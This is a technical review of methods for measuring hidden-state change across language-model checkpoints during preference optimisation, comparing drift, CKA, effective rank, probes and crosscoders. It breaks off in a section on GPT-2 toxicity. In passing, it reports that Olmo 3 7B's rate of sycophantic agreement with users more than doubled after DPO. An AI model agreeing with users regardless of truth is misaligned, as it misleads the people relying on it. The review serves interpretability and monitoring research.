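# Monitoring representation change across checkpoints during preference optimisation of open-weight language models

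## Preference optimisation, checkpoints and hidden states

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that uses judgements of which answers are better. Each judgement leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make answers like the preferred one more likely. These adjustments also change what the model computes between input and output. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step of training. If a developer publishes checkpoints, outsiders can run the same text through two of them and measure how much the intermediate computation has changed.

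Researchers disagree about how hidden states change during preference optimisation. Some think the change is confined to a few layers or directions, and others that it reaches most of the network. The evidence comes largely from small models and single training runs, and much of it compares finished models rather than successive checkpoints.

### Hidden states and the residual stream

The models discussed here are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turn each token into a vector, typically of a few thousand numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers, and Qwen2.5 1.5B has 28. A token's vector after a given layer is called a hidden state, and it depends on that token and everything before it. The final token's hidden state at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next token, which is one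 reason Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) take their main measurements there in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the hidden state after layer 10 is the token's starting vector plus the outputs of ten layers. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it makes the origin of a change harder to locate. Suppose training alters only layer 3, which now adds an extra vector v. Unless a later layer cancels v, it stays in the sum through the final layer. The later layers also compute different outputs, even though their weights are unchanged, because their input has changed. A difference observed at layer 20 may therefore have started in an earlier layer.

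### The order of training

In pretraining, a language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference optimisation usually follows. Some developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards the model when a program confirms that its answer is correct, such as the solution to a mathematics problem.

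*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that was trained in this order. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens and was followed by two shorter stages on further text, then SFT, preference optimisation and RLVR. Training the 32-billion-parameter base model took about 47 days, and the stages after it took about 9. The team ran each of these later stages several times with different learning rates and other settings, so the published model comes from one of several runs.

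### The DPO loss

Most of the open releases discussed here use direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its data are prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The judgement need not come from a person: for 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs, as *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) recounts, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one the rejected answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for one pair as

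$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w is the chosen answer and y_l is the rejected one. The model in training is π, and π_ref is the frozen reference model, usually a copy of the SFT model. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

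Suppose the reference model gives the chosen answer a log-probability of −40 and the rejected answer −38, a slight preference for the wrong one. Training starts from a copy of the reference model, so both log-ratios are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Some steps later, the model gives the chosen answer −38 and the rejected one −43. The log-ratios are now +2 and −5, a gap of 7. With β at 0.1, σ(0.7) is 0.668 and the loss has fallen to 0.403.

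The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. If the two log-probabilities had dropped to −45 and −52, the log-ratios would be −5 and −14, the gap would be 9 and the loss would be 0.341. This loss is lower, even though the chosen answer has become less likely than it was at the start. The loss also has no term for hidden states. Many different internal changes could produce the same gap, so we have to measure the hidden states to find where the change occurs.

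Rafailov and colleagues start from an objective that maximises reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. A larger β penalises departure from the reference model more. The best model under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward higher by 1, the odds in its favour become about 22,000 to 1 with β at 0.1, and about 7 to 1 with β at 0.5. Solving the same expression for the reward gives β times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's, which leaves the bracket in the loss.

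With a larger β, a smaller gap is enough to bring σ to a given value. For σ to reach 0.9, the gap must be 22 when β is 0.1 but only 4.4 when β is 0.5. Training to the optimum with a larger β therefore leaves the model closer to the reference model, although readers sometimes take β for the strength of the preference signal because it multiplies the gap in the loss. Real runs stop before the optimum, however, and the gradient also carries a factor of β, so a larger value gives a harder push at the first step. How a sweep of β values affects hidden states is an empirical question, which comes up again in the discussion of ordinary variation between runs.

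### Other methods, and LoRA

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method, trains a separate reward model on the judgements, samples new answers from the language model and reinforces those that score well, with a β-weighted penalty for moving away from the reference model. It keeps four models in memory at once, compared with two for DPO (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) removes one of PPO's four models by sampling several answers to each prompt and scoring each against the group's average. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single answers marked good or bad, without pairs. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) drops the reference model and compares the two answers' average log-probability per token, requiring the chosen answer's average to be higher by a set margin. Odds ratio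 preference optimisation (ORPO) also drops the reference model and adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, merging the two stages. Because SimPO and ORPO have no reference model, whoever measures change has to choose the baseline checkpoint.

Developers also use PPO and GRPO for RLVR, where a checking program replaces the reward model, so a run with either algorithm does not necessarily use preferences.

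Many experimenters lack the computing resources to update every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to each, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 addition to it needs 131,072, less than 1 per cent as many. The addition can shift the matrix's output in at most 16 directions. If a LoRA run changes few directions, LoRA is therefore part of the reason, and full fine-tuning is a fairer test of how many directions preference optimisation changes. *GAW-PO* (2026), which proposes a variant of preference optimisation, trains all the weights and attaches a rank-64 adapter only to measure gradients.

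### Which checkpoints outsiders can get

A service that returns only text gives no access to hidden states. With open weights, an outsider can read every layer, replace one model's hidden states with another's and repeat the measurement on new prompts. Tracking a change during preference optimisation also requires checkpoints saved partway through, and these are scarce.

Ettinger and colleagues state that the Olmo 3 release includes every stage and checkpoint, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) announces thousands of intermediate checkpoints for the previous generation. Fewer checkpoints are available from the preference stage. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list one SFT and one DPO checkpoint for OLMo 2 1B, followed by RLVR checkpoints every 200 steps. Maruyama and Pace, in a technical report from the MARS 4.0 research programme, used 39 checkpoints of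 Olmo 3 7B, including one SFT checkpoint, one DPO checkpoint and the final model. The model card for Ai2's *Olmo 3 7B Instruct DPO* also lists one model per stage.

The table also includes other model families. These come from the model lists in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) and *Coopshift* (2026), which both compare training stages, and from the model cards for Ai2's *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B* and *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3.1 8B*.

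| Release | Preference stage | Listed checkpoints from that stage | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B β; Tülu 2 7B and 13B | DPO | End of stage | *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | DPO | End of stage | *Coopshift* |
| Tülu 3 8B, 70B and 405B | DPO | End of stage | Ai2 |
| Tülu 3.1 8B | None of its own; starts from Tülu 3's DPO model | None new | Ai2 |
| OLMo 2 1B | DPO | End of stage | Yahia and colleagues |
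| OLMo 2 7B, 13B and 32B | DPO | End of stage | *Answering in the User's Variety* |
| Olmo 3 7B and 32B | DPO | End of stage | Ai2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | DPO | End of stage; intermediate steps unconfirmed | Ai2 |

No release in the table has a confirmed public series of checkpoints from within its preference stage. The nearest candidate is the newest release, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct DPO. In that model's card, Ai2 writes that it has released checkpoints with names of the form step_XXXX, such as step_1375. But Ai2 gives the same example in the card for the reinforcement-learning model that follows, so the passage may have been copied. A repository can also hold checkpoints that its card does not mention. The card for Olmo 3 32B Think DPO names no steps but includes code for listing the repository's checkpoints, and anyone planning a study should run that code first. Ettinger and colleagues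 count Marin, Apertus and K2-V2 as fully open too, but that label does not establish whether intermediate checkpoints from their preference stages are available.

When intermediate checkpoints are missing, researchers usually repeat the training. Li and colleagues obtained their intermediate SFT and DPO checkpoints for Tülu 3 8B by re-running Ai2's published recipe with its settings unchanged. *GAW-PO* starts from Olmo 3's released 7B SFT model and uses about 209,000 of its preference pairs, 80 per cent of the original set. Outsiders have also published SFT re-runs. *OLMo-3-32B SFT*, from cbai-eval-awareness, has checkpoints every 25 steps for the first 100 steps, and *OLMo-3-7B-Think-SFT Training Checkpoints* has 20 checkpoints from a longer run. A re-run shows how the recipe behaves but does not recover the path that the released model took. Comparing runs of different lengths also requires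 a common scale, so *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) compares checkpoints at each tenth of a run.

### Four senses of local change

When researchers call a change local, they may mean any of four things.

A change is local in depth if it is confined to a few layers. Yahia and colleagues tested whether base and instruct models differ in this way in how they process social stereotypes. They added noise to the words that name a group or profession, restored the original hidden states at one layer and token at a time, and measured how much of the model's preference for the stereotyped sentence returned. The profiles across layers looked much alike for base and instruct models in all three model families. These were finished models, so the result reflects all the training between base and instruct, not DPO alone.

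A change is local in direction when hidden states move along only a few of the thousands of possible directions. At layer 15 of Olmo 3 7B, Maruyama and Pace computed the vector from the average hidden state for harmless prompts to the average for harmful ones. A DPO run that moved hidden states only along this vector would be local in direction. They observed that the vector itself turned, most between the base model and SFT, and little further through DPO and the final model.

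A network's units are its individual neurons, weights or features, where features are patterns that researchers extract from hidden states. A LoRA adapter on a single matrix is local in units because it changes only that matrix's effective weights.

Locality in inputs means that the change appears only for some kinds of prompt. The behaviour of Olmo 3 7B is a likely example. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that the model's rate of sycophantic agreement, which means agreeing with the user's claims whether or not they are right, more than doubled after DPO. Test prompts in which the user expresses no view could miss this increase entirely.

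A change can be local in one sense and broad in another. Suppose the model adds the extra vector v from layer 3 only when a prompt asks for medical advice. The altered weights are all in one layer, but on those prompts the hidden states differ at every layer from the third onward. At layer 3 the change lies along a single direction, but v may have non-zero entries in nearly every coordinate, so the change would look broad if measured by the number of coordinates affected. On a test set without medical questions, the hidden states would not change at all.

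### What a monitor might answer

Someone who compares checkpoints may want to know whether the model has changed, where, and whether the change matters. Training moves the weights at nearly every step, so the model has almost always changed, and it is more useful to ask whether the change exceeds what ordinary runs produce. They can't say where it changed until they pick one of the four senses. Whether the change matters depends on the behaviour in question, and judging that takes evidence about the behaviour. Between the SFT and DPO checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, Yahia and colleagues found that the share of sentence pairs in which the model favoured the stereotype rose from 59.1 to 59.9 per cent, a difference of 14 pairs in 1,677. Over the same stage, accuracy on a set of hard science questions rose from 36.0 to 40.2 per cent. A single distance between the two checkpoints' hidden states would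 not show that one behaviour changed more than the other.

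## How change in hidden states is measured

To compare two checkpoints, researchers run the same prompts through both and record the hidden state of one chosen token at one chosen layer. This produces a matrix for each checkpoint, with a row for each of the n prompts and a column for each of the d coordinates of the hidden state. H is the matrix from the earlier checkpoint and H′ is the matrix from the later one. Both checkpoints must process identical text. If each writes its own answer, tokens at the same position in the two answers follow different words, and any difference between their hidden states mixes a change in the model with a change in its input.

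### Relative drift and cosine

The most direct measure subtracts one matrix from the other. Wu (2026), in *Representation Drift in Continual Learning*, defines relative drift as

$$r = \frac{\|H' - H\|_F}{\|H\|_F}$$

where the norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A value of 0 means that the hidden states are identical, and a value of 1 means that the change is as large as the original vectors. For a single prompt, let ρ be the new vector's length divided by the old one's, and c the cosine of the angle between them. The squared drift then splits exactly into two parts:

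$$\frac{\|h' - h\|^2}{\|h\|^2} = (\rho - 1)^2 + 2\rho(1 - c)$$

The term (ρ − 1)² comes from the change in length, and the rest from the change in direction. Some studies report only the cosine. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026), which compares ways of pretraining, averages it over token positions. If a hidden state doubles in length without changing direction, its relative drift is 1, but its cosine is also 1, the same as if it had not changed at all.

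Both measures compare each coordinate in one checkpoint with the same coordinate in the other. This makes sense within one run, because the later checkpoint was trained from the earlier one, but not for two models trained from different random starts, where coordinate 7 of one has no particular relation to coordinate 7 of the other.

Relative drift does not measure how many directions a change spans, or whether the output depends on that change. It also gives more weight to prompts with long hidden-state vectors. In one of Wu's comparisons, the pooled drift was 26 per cent, while the median per-prompt drift was 13 per cent.

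### Linear CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two checkpoints arrange the prompts relative to one another. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(H, H') = \frac{\|H'^{\top} H\|_F^2}{\|H^{\top} H\|_F \, \|H'^{\top} H'\|_F}$$

CKA can also be calculated from two n by n tables, one per checkpoint, containing the dot product of the hidden states for every pair of prompts. It is the cosine similarity of the two tables, so it is 1 when they are identical up to an overall scale.

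CKA does not change when all the hidden states are rotated together, because rotation preserves their dot products. It also subtracts the means, which removes any shift that the prompts share. If preference optimisation added the same vector to every prompt's hidden state, CKA would therefore stay at 1, however long the vector was. Wu reports CKA only as an auxiliary figure because, if the final output matrix is frozen, rotating or rescaling the hidden states changes the model's predictions but not CKA.

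Directions with large variance dominate the score. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe linear CKA as resembling canonical correlation analysis, an older method that pairs up correlated directions in two data sets, with each direction weighted by the variance it explains. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that when one principal component changes, the effect on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance. (Principal components are perpendicular directions through the data, sorted from most variance to least.)

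### Effective rank and the decay exponent

The variances along the principal components are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … of the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Li and colleagues turn them into shares, p_i = λ_i / Σλ_j, and compute effective rank, also called RankMe, as

$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the effective rank is k. Li and colleagues also fit a power law, λ_i ∝ i^(−α), to the variance λ_i of each component i. A larger α means that variance falls off faster, so fewer directions account for most of it. They use both measures to follow Tülu 3.1 through its training stages, and their result is consistent with the view that change reaches most of the network.

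Each of these numbers describes a single checkpoint. Both would stay the same if all the directions changed but the variances along them did not. The number of prompts also sets an upper limit, because n centred vectors span at most n − 1 directions. With 128 prompts, the effective rank cannot exceed 127, whatever the width of the model.

CKA gives most weight to the directions in which representations vary most, but a task may depend little on those directions. When Li and colleagues removed the ten directions of greatest variance from OLMo 2 7B's representations, accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, fell from 0.970 to 0.966. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 0.155.

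### Principal angles and projector overlap

A change may also turn the subspace that the hidden states occupy. Take the top k principal components of each checkpoint and store them as the columns of two matrices, U and V. The singular values of UᵀV are the cosines of the principal angles. The smallest angle is the closest that any direction in one subspace comes to any direction in the other, the next angle repeats the search among directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. Projector overlap condenses the k angles into one number:

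$$\mathrm{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\|U^{\top} V\|_F^2 = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/d, which is about 0.002 for ten directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

Overlap does not measure changes within the subspace, such as a rotation or a redistribution of variance. It also depends on k. If the tenth and eleventh components have almost equal variance, a tiny change can swap their order and lower the overlap for k = 10 from 1 to 0.9.

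### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 coordinates, but only 100 are ever nonzero. Each of those 100 is +1 or −1 for each prompt, with no correlation between coordinates, so every vector has length 10. Now consider three possible later checkpoints. In the first, one of the 100 coordinates is ten times larger. In the second, the 100 coordinates are grouped in pairs, and each pair (a, b) has become (−b, a), a rotation by 90 degrees. In the third, all 100 values have moved to coordinates that were previously zero.

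| Measure | One direction multiplied by 10 | All 100 rotated by 90 degrees | All 100 moved to unused directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative drift | 0.90 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Cosine | 0.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |
| Effective rank (100 before) | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| Projector overlap, k = 100 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Effective rank of the difference H′ − H | 1 | 100 | 100 |

For the stretched coordinate, the numerator of CKA is 10² + 99 = 199. The two norms in the denominator are √100 = 10 and √(100² + 99) ≈ 100.5, so CKA is 0.198. The stretched direction now has a variance of 100 out of a total of 199, or about half, so effective rank falls to 20. Both measures make this look like a large reorganisation of the whole layer, even though 99 of the 100 directions are unchanged. The rotation changes every direction but does not affect either measure.

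Computing effective rank on the difference H′ − H separates these cases, because the stretch moves hidden states along one direction and the rotation moves them along 100. If every prompt shifts by the same vector, however, centring removes the whole difference, so the average shift should be reported separately.

"Effective rank" also has more than one definition. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) computes it from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. By that definition, the stretched example falls only to 88. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) compares the eigenvalue version with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is never higher than the eigenvalue version. The participation ratio of the stretched example is 3.9. Figures from different papers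 are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

### Where CKA and drift disagreed

Wu's October 2026 study reports both kinds of measure on a large language model, though for continual learning, where a model learns one task after another, and not for preference optimisation. Wu taught Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a 48-layer model, to inflect words in seven languages in turn, and compared three ways of storing what it learned. The first updated only a lookup table of vectors indexed by short runs of tokens, the second kept training a single LoRA adapter, and the third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the weights. Wu then measured how far the hidden states for unrelated mathematics and code problems had moved from those of the original model, at the last token of the prompt and just before the output matrix.

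| Update method | Drift, mathematics | CKA, mathematics | Drift, code | CKA, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table only | 26% | 0.63 | 15% | 0.99 |
| One LoRA adapter throughout | 97% | 0.37 | 39% | 0.90 |
| New adapter per language, merged | 64% | 0.13 | 35% | 0.91 |

Drift and CKA rank the methods in the same order on code but not on mathematics, where the single adapter caused the most drift and the merged adapters had by far the lowest CKA. In every case, more than 96 per cent of the squared drift came from changes in direction, and vector lengths mostly stayed within a few per cent of their old values. Stretching a vector along one axis also turns it, so multiplying one coordinate by 10 in the worked example counts as 79 per cent directional. The directional share therefore does not show whether the hidden states moved along few directions or many.

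Wu could not tell from either measure whether a change was harmful. The single adapter cut accuracy on the mathematics problems from 55.5 to 25.0 per cent, and the merged adapters raised it to 73.4 per cent. However, much of both changes came from how often the model gave its final answer in a form the marking program could parse.

The study also shows why a monitor should compare checkpoints with a fixed baseline. Distances between successive checkpoints do not add up to the distance from the start, because later steps can undo earlier ones. With the lookup table, the final squared drift on mathematics was 15 per cent of the sum of the squared changes in each round, compared with 56 per cent for the single adapter. Comparing only successive rounds would have shown the lookup-table model moving repeatedly, but not that it kept returning to roughly the same place. These results come from one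 seed, one order of tasks, 128 mathematics problems and 64 code problems.

### Criticisms of CKA

Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, showed that moving part of a data set can destroy the score without affecting anything a classifier needs. They took an image classifier's hidden states for 10,000 pictures and shifted one subset in a direction that did not cross the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly towards 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90 per cent accuracy. They also derived the limit that CKA approaches as the shift grows. If a fraction f of the points stays in place and the rest move ever further along one direction, the score tends to

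$$\frac{f}{1-f}\cdot\frac{\|\text{mean of the fixed points}\|^2}{\text{mean squared length}}\cdot\sqrt{\text{participation ratio}}$$

The result holds even when the two versions differ by a single point. In the worked example with 1,000 prompts, moving one prompt's vector far enough would lower CKA to 0.01. The shift has to be large, since moving the vector by about 30 times its own length lowers CKA only to 0.12. Davari and colleagues also needed a long shift in their single-point test. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* (2026) perturbed 2 per cent of the points, and CKA also fell close to 0 as the perturbation grew.

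According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), single hidden-state coordinates reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, while the largest in OLMo 2 7B are 30 to 40, in the final layers. In models with extreme values, one or two components can account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, so CKA there mostly compares one or two directions. Relative drift can also understate changes in the other coordinates, since a change of length 100 in them is only about 1 per cent of a vector of length 8,000.

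CKA can also stay high after large changes. Replacing the values in the other 99 directions of the worked example's stretched checkpoint with unrelated ones gives a relative drift of 1.0 but a CKA of 0.99. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested for this problem in BERT, an older language model, by deleting its low-variance components in stages and training a sentiment classifier on what remained. CKA followed the classifier's loss of accuracy much less closely than two rival measures did. In *Geometric Stability* (2026), CKA was still 0.993 after language representations were compressed to their top 300 components.

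Two networks can compute the same function and still have a low linear CKA score. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs such pairs, with linear CKA tending to 0, by duplicating units. Copies of a unit add variance along its direction, and the next layer can compensate by giving each copy a smaller weight.

The remaining problem is that using too few prompts inflates the score. The table of dot products includes each prompt paired with itself. These entries are always positive, and with few prompts they make up a large share of the total. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, approximate the score of two unrelated random matrices, which is d/(d + n + 1) when both have width d and there are n prompts. For a width of 4,096, that is 0.98 with 100 prompts, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.29 with 10,000.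 The formula assumes that all the columns vary independently, so hidden states that vary mainly along a few directions have a lower baseline. But the bias always makes a later checkpoint look more like an earlier one than it is.

### Corrections

The usual remedy for the sampling bias is debiased CKA, which sets the diagonals of both tables to zero and adjusts for their removal. *MIRCID* (2026), a paper on drug modelling, writes the formula out in full. With K and L as the two tables of dot products after that step, and **1** as a column of ones,

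$$h(K, L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(KL) + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^{\top}K\mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^{\top}L\mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2\,\mathbf{1}^{\top}KL\mathbf{1}}{n-2}\right]$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\mathrm{debiased}} = \frac{h(K, L)}{\sqrt{h(K, K)\,h(L, L)}}$$

Debiased CKA can be negative. When Murphy and colleagues compared random matrices with up to 250,000 columns, it stayed near 0 while ordinary CKA rose towards 1. In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, adding noise or shuffling the prompts raised ordinary CKA, as if the representations had become more alike, but did not raise debiased CKA. Recording only some of the coordinates to save memory introduces a different bias, which *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) traces to the denominator.

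Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They shuffle the rows of one matrix many times, so that prompts no longer match, and recompute the score each time. Scores below a high percentile of the shuffled scores count as zero, and the rest are rescaled so that the maximum remains 1. Two checkpoints from the same run would nearly always pass this test, because it shows only whether they are related at all. Other runs are needed for comparison to judge whether the checkpoints differ by more than ordinary runs do.

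Gröger and colleagues also warn against searching all pairs of layers and reporting the best match, since the maximum of many noisy scores is high by chance. They correct for this by repeating the whole search on the shuffled data, so that the comparison includes the effect of searching. The same reasoning applies to a monitor that reports whichever layer changed most.

Debiasing does not reduce the effect of outliers. *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* replaces distances with their order, so an outlier's distance matters only through its rank. Davari and colleagues recommend reporting several measures, including Procrustes distance, which rotates H′ as close to H as possible and measures the remaining distance. In the worked example, it would be 0.9 for the stretched coordinate, the same as relative drift, and 0 for the rotation. Reporting both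 measures shows how much of a change a rotation could account for.

### Probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict one property of the input, such as whether a request is harmful, from the hidden state h. It computes σ(w·h + b), where w is a learned direction and b a constant. Applying a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint to a later one tests whether the property is still readable along the same direction, while training a new probe on the later checkpoint tests whether it is readable along any direction. After the 90-degree rotation in the worked example, an old probe that relied on one coordinate would do no better than guessing, but a new probe would match the old one's original accuracy.

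A high probe score is hard to interpret without a baseline, because a probe with enough training data can learn some tasks from almost any representation. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four very small models, the largest with 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, and tested whether they had learned who did what to whom in a sentence. They report F1, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers. For the largest model, a linear readout scored 26 when the transformer layers were untrained, 45 when they were pretrained and frozen, and 66 when fine-tuning updated everything. Without the untrained baseline, a reader could wrongly attribute the whole score of 45 to pretraining. Some of that score also comes from the token embeddings, which remained trainable in the frozen condition.

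Griffiths and Musolesi distinguish between information that a probe can extract and information that pretraining put in the hidden states. For monitoring, it also matters that a probe may succeed on information the model never uses to produce its output. Activation patching can test for this by replacing hidden states and checking whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Probes also cover only the properties that someone thought to label.

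### Crosscoders and the features they invent

A crosscoder looks for changed features without a list of labels. It learns a dictionary in which each entry j is a feature with one strength f_j(x), shared by both models, and a separate direction for each model. It then rebuilds the hidden state of each model m as

$$\tilde{h}^{m}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{m} + b^{m}$$

Training penalises the use of many features at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in this way. They sorted features by the relative length of the two directions:

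$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\mathrm{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\mathrm{base}}\|)}\right)$$

A value near 0.5 means the feature matters about equally in both models. Values from 0.9 to 1 mark it as exclusive to the chat model, and earlier researchers assumed these features represented concepts that chat training had created.

Minder and colleagues found that many features that looked exclusive to the chat model were products of the crosscoder's penalty. The original crosscoder's loss includes an L1 penalty, f_j(‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖), which grows in proportion to the length of each direction. Suppose, for simplicity, that a feature always has strength 1 and contributes a length a to a model's hidden state, and that the penalty has weight λ. The learned length d minimises (a − d)² + λd, so it equals a − λ/2, or 0 if that is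 negative. With λ at 2, a contribution of 2 in the chat model shrinks to 1, and a contribution of 1 in the base model shrinks to 0. The feature then scores Δ = 1 and looks exclusive to the chat model, although its true contribution in the base model is half that in the chat model. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The other fault, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder describes one concept with a separate feature for each model. This can happen because the penalty is no higher than for a single shared feature. Some features that seemed exclusive to one model came in pairs, one for each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

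They test for both faults with latent scaling. For a feature that looks exclusive to the chat model, they find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's actual hidden states, then divide that by the multiple that best fits the chat model's. The ratio is near 0 if the feature is truly exclusive and near 1 if it is shared. In the simplified case the ratio is 0.5, which reveals the error. Fitting the feature separately to what the crosscoder reconstructed and to what it missed shows which fault occurred.

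A BatchTopK crosscoder fixes this by changing how training limits the number of features. It keeps only the strongest features across a batch of text and does not penalise the length of a direction, so weak contributions no longer shrink to nothing. Minder and colleagues found that most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat model in the L1 version failed their test, while most of those in the BatchTopK version passed. They also added features to the base model's hidden states and ran the result through the rest of the chat model. In the BatchTopK version, the half of the features with the highest Δ closed 50 per cent of the gap to the chat model's predictions over the first nine tokens measured, and the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 version, the features with the highest Δ did no better than the rest.

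Even with the corrected method, using every feature closed only 59 per cent of the gap over full responses, so what the dictionary failed to reconstruct also affects behaviour. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, so it cannot show whether training created new structure or put existing structure to new use. The experiments compared only finished models, at one middle layer.

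### Tokens, layers and prompts

The choice of token can change the measured drift by almost half. For the single LoRA adapter in Wu's study, drift on mathematics was 97 per cent at the last token of the prompt but between 50 and 63 per cent at four points in the reference answer. Minder and colleagues found that 40 per cent of the features exclusive to the chat model responded mainly to template tokens, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Averaging over all the tokens in a long document would dilute a change at those few positions. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that extremely large values tend to appear at the start of the text and at tokens such as full stops, so these positions need separate treatment. When averaging over a group of tokens, the choice of group also matters. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared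 training stages of two robot-control models and found that one had changed most at the text tokens, while the other had kept its text representations and changed mainly at the image tokens.

Measured drift varies at least as much with depth. For the same adapter, it was 13 per cent at layer 1, 139 per cent at layer 36 and 100 per cent at layer 48. When Wu trained only the lookup table, which feeds into the model at layer 2, drift on mathematics stayed below 10 per cent through layer 25. It peaked at 36 per cent at the last layer, dozens of layers away from the only part that training had changed.

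The choice of prompts also matters. Wu found that drift on prompts in the languages the model had learned predicted how much of those languages it forgot, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across 18 combinations of language and method. Drift on general mathematics and code problems did not predict this forgetting. General prompts are still useful alongside the targeted ones for checking whether the change extends further.

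There is no standard number of prompts for measuring change in hidden states. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found linear CKA stable with samples of 10,000 images, while a version of CKA more sensitive to close neighbours still varied slightly at 30,000. Those were vision models, and language models with wider hidden states may need larger samples. Researchers can check their sample size by computing the score on several random subsets of their prompts and seeing how much it varies. They should also state the exact CKA formula they used, since *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (2024) shows that published variants give different scores on identical data.

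## The view that the change is confined to a few layers or directions

Some researchers hold that a model acquires both its knowledge and its unwanted behaviour in pretraining, and that preference optimisation makes only a small correction, redirecting the model's computation at a few points. If they are right, someone comparing checkpoints could monitor those points and largely ignore the rest of the network. But the studies behind this view found different kinds of local change, and they differ on which layers matter.

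### Toxicity in GPT-2

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, an older model with 24 layers, write less toxic text, and then looked for what had changed. They concentrated on the MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token's vector separately. Each block in this model has 4,096 neurons. Neuron i has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i, and for an input x the block adds

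$$\sum_i \phi(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

to the residual stream, where φ is the activation function. A neuron whose key points in the same direction as x therefore adds a large multiple of its value vector.

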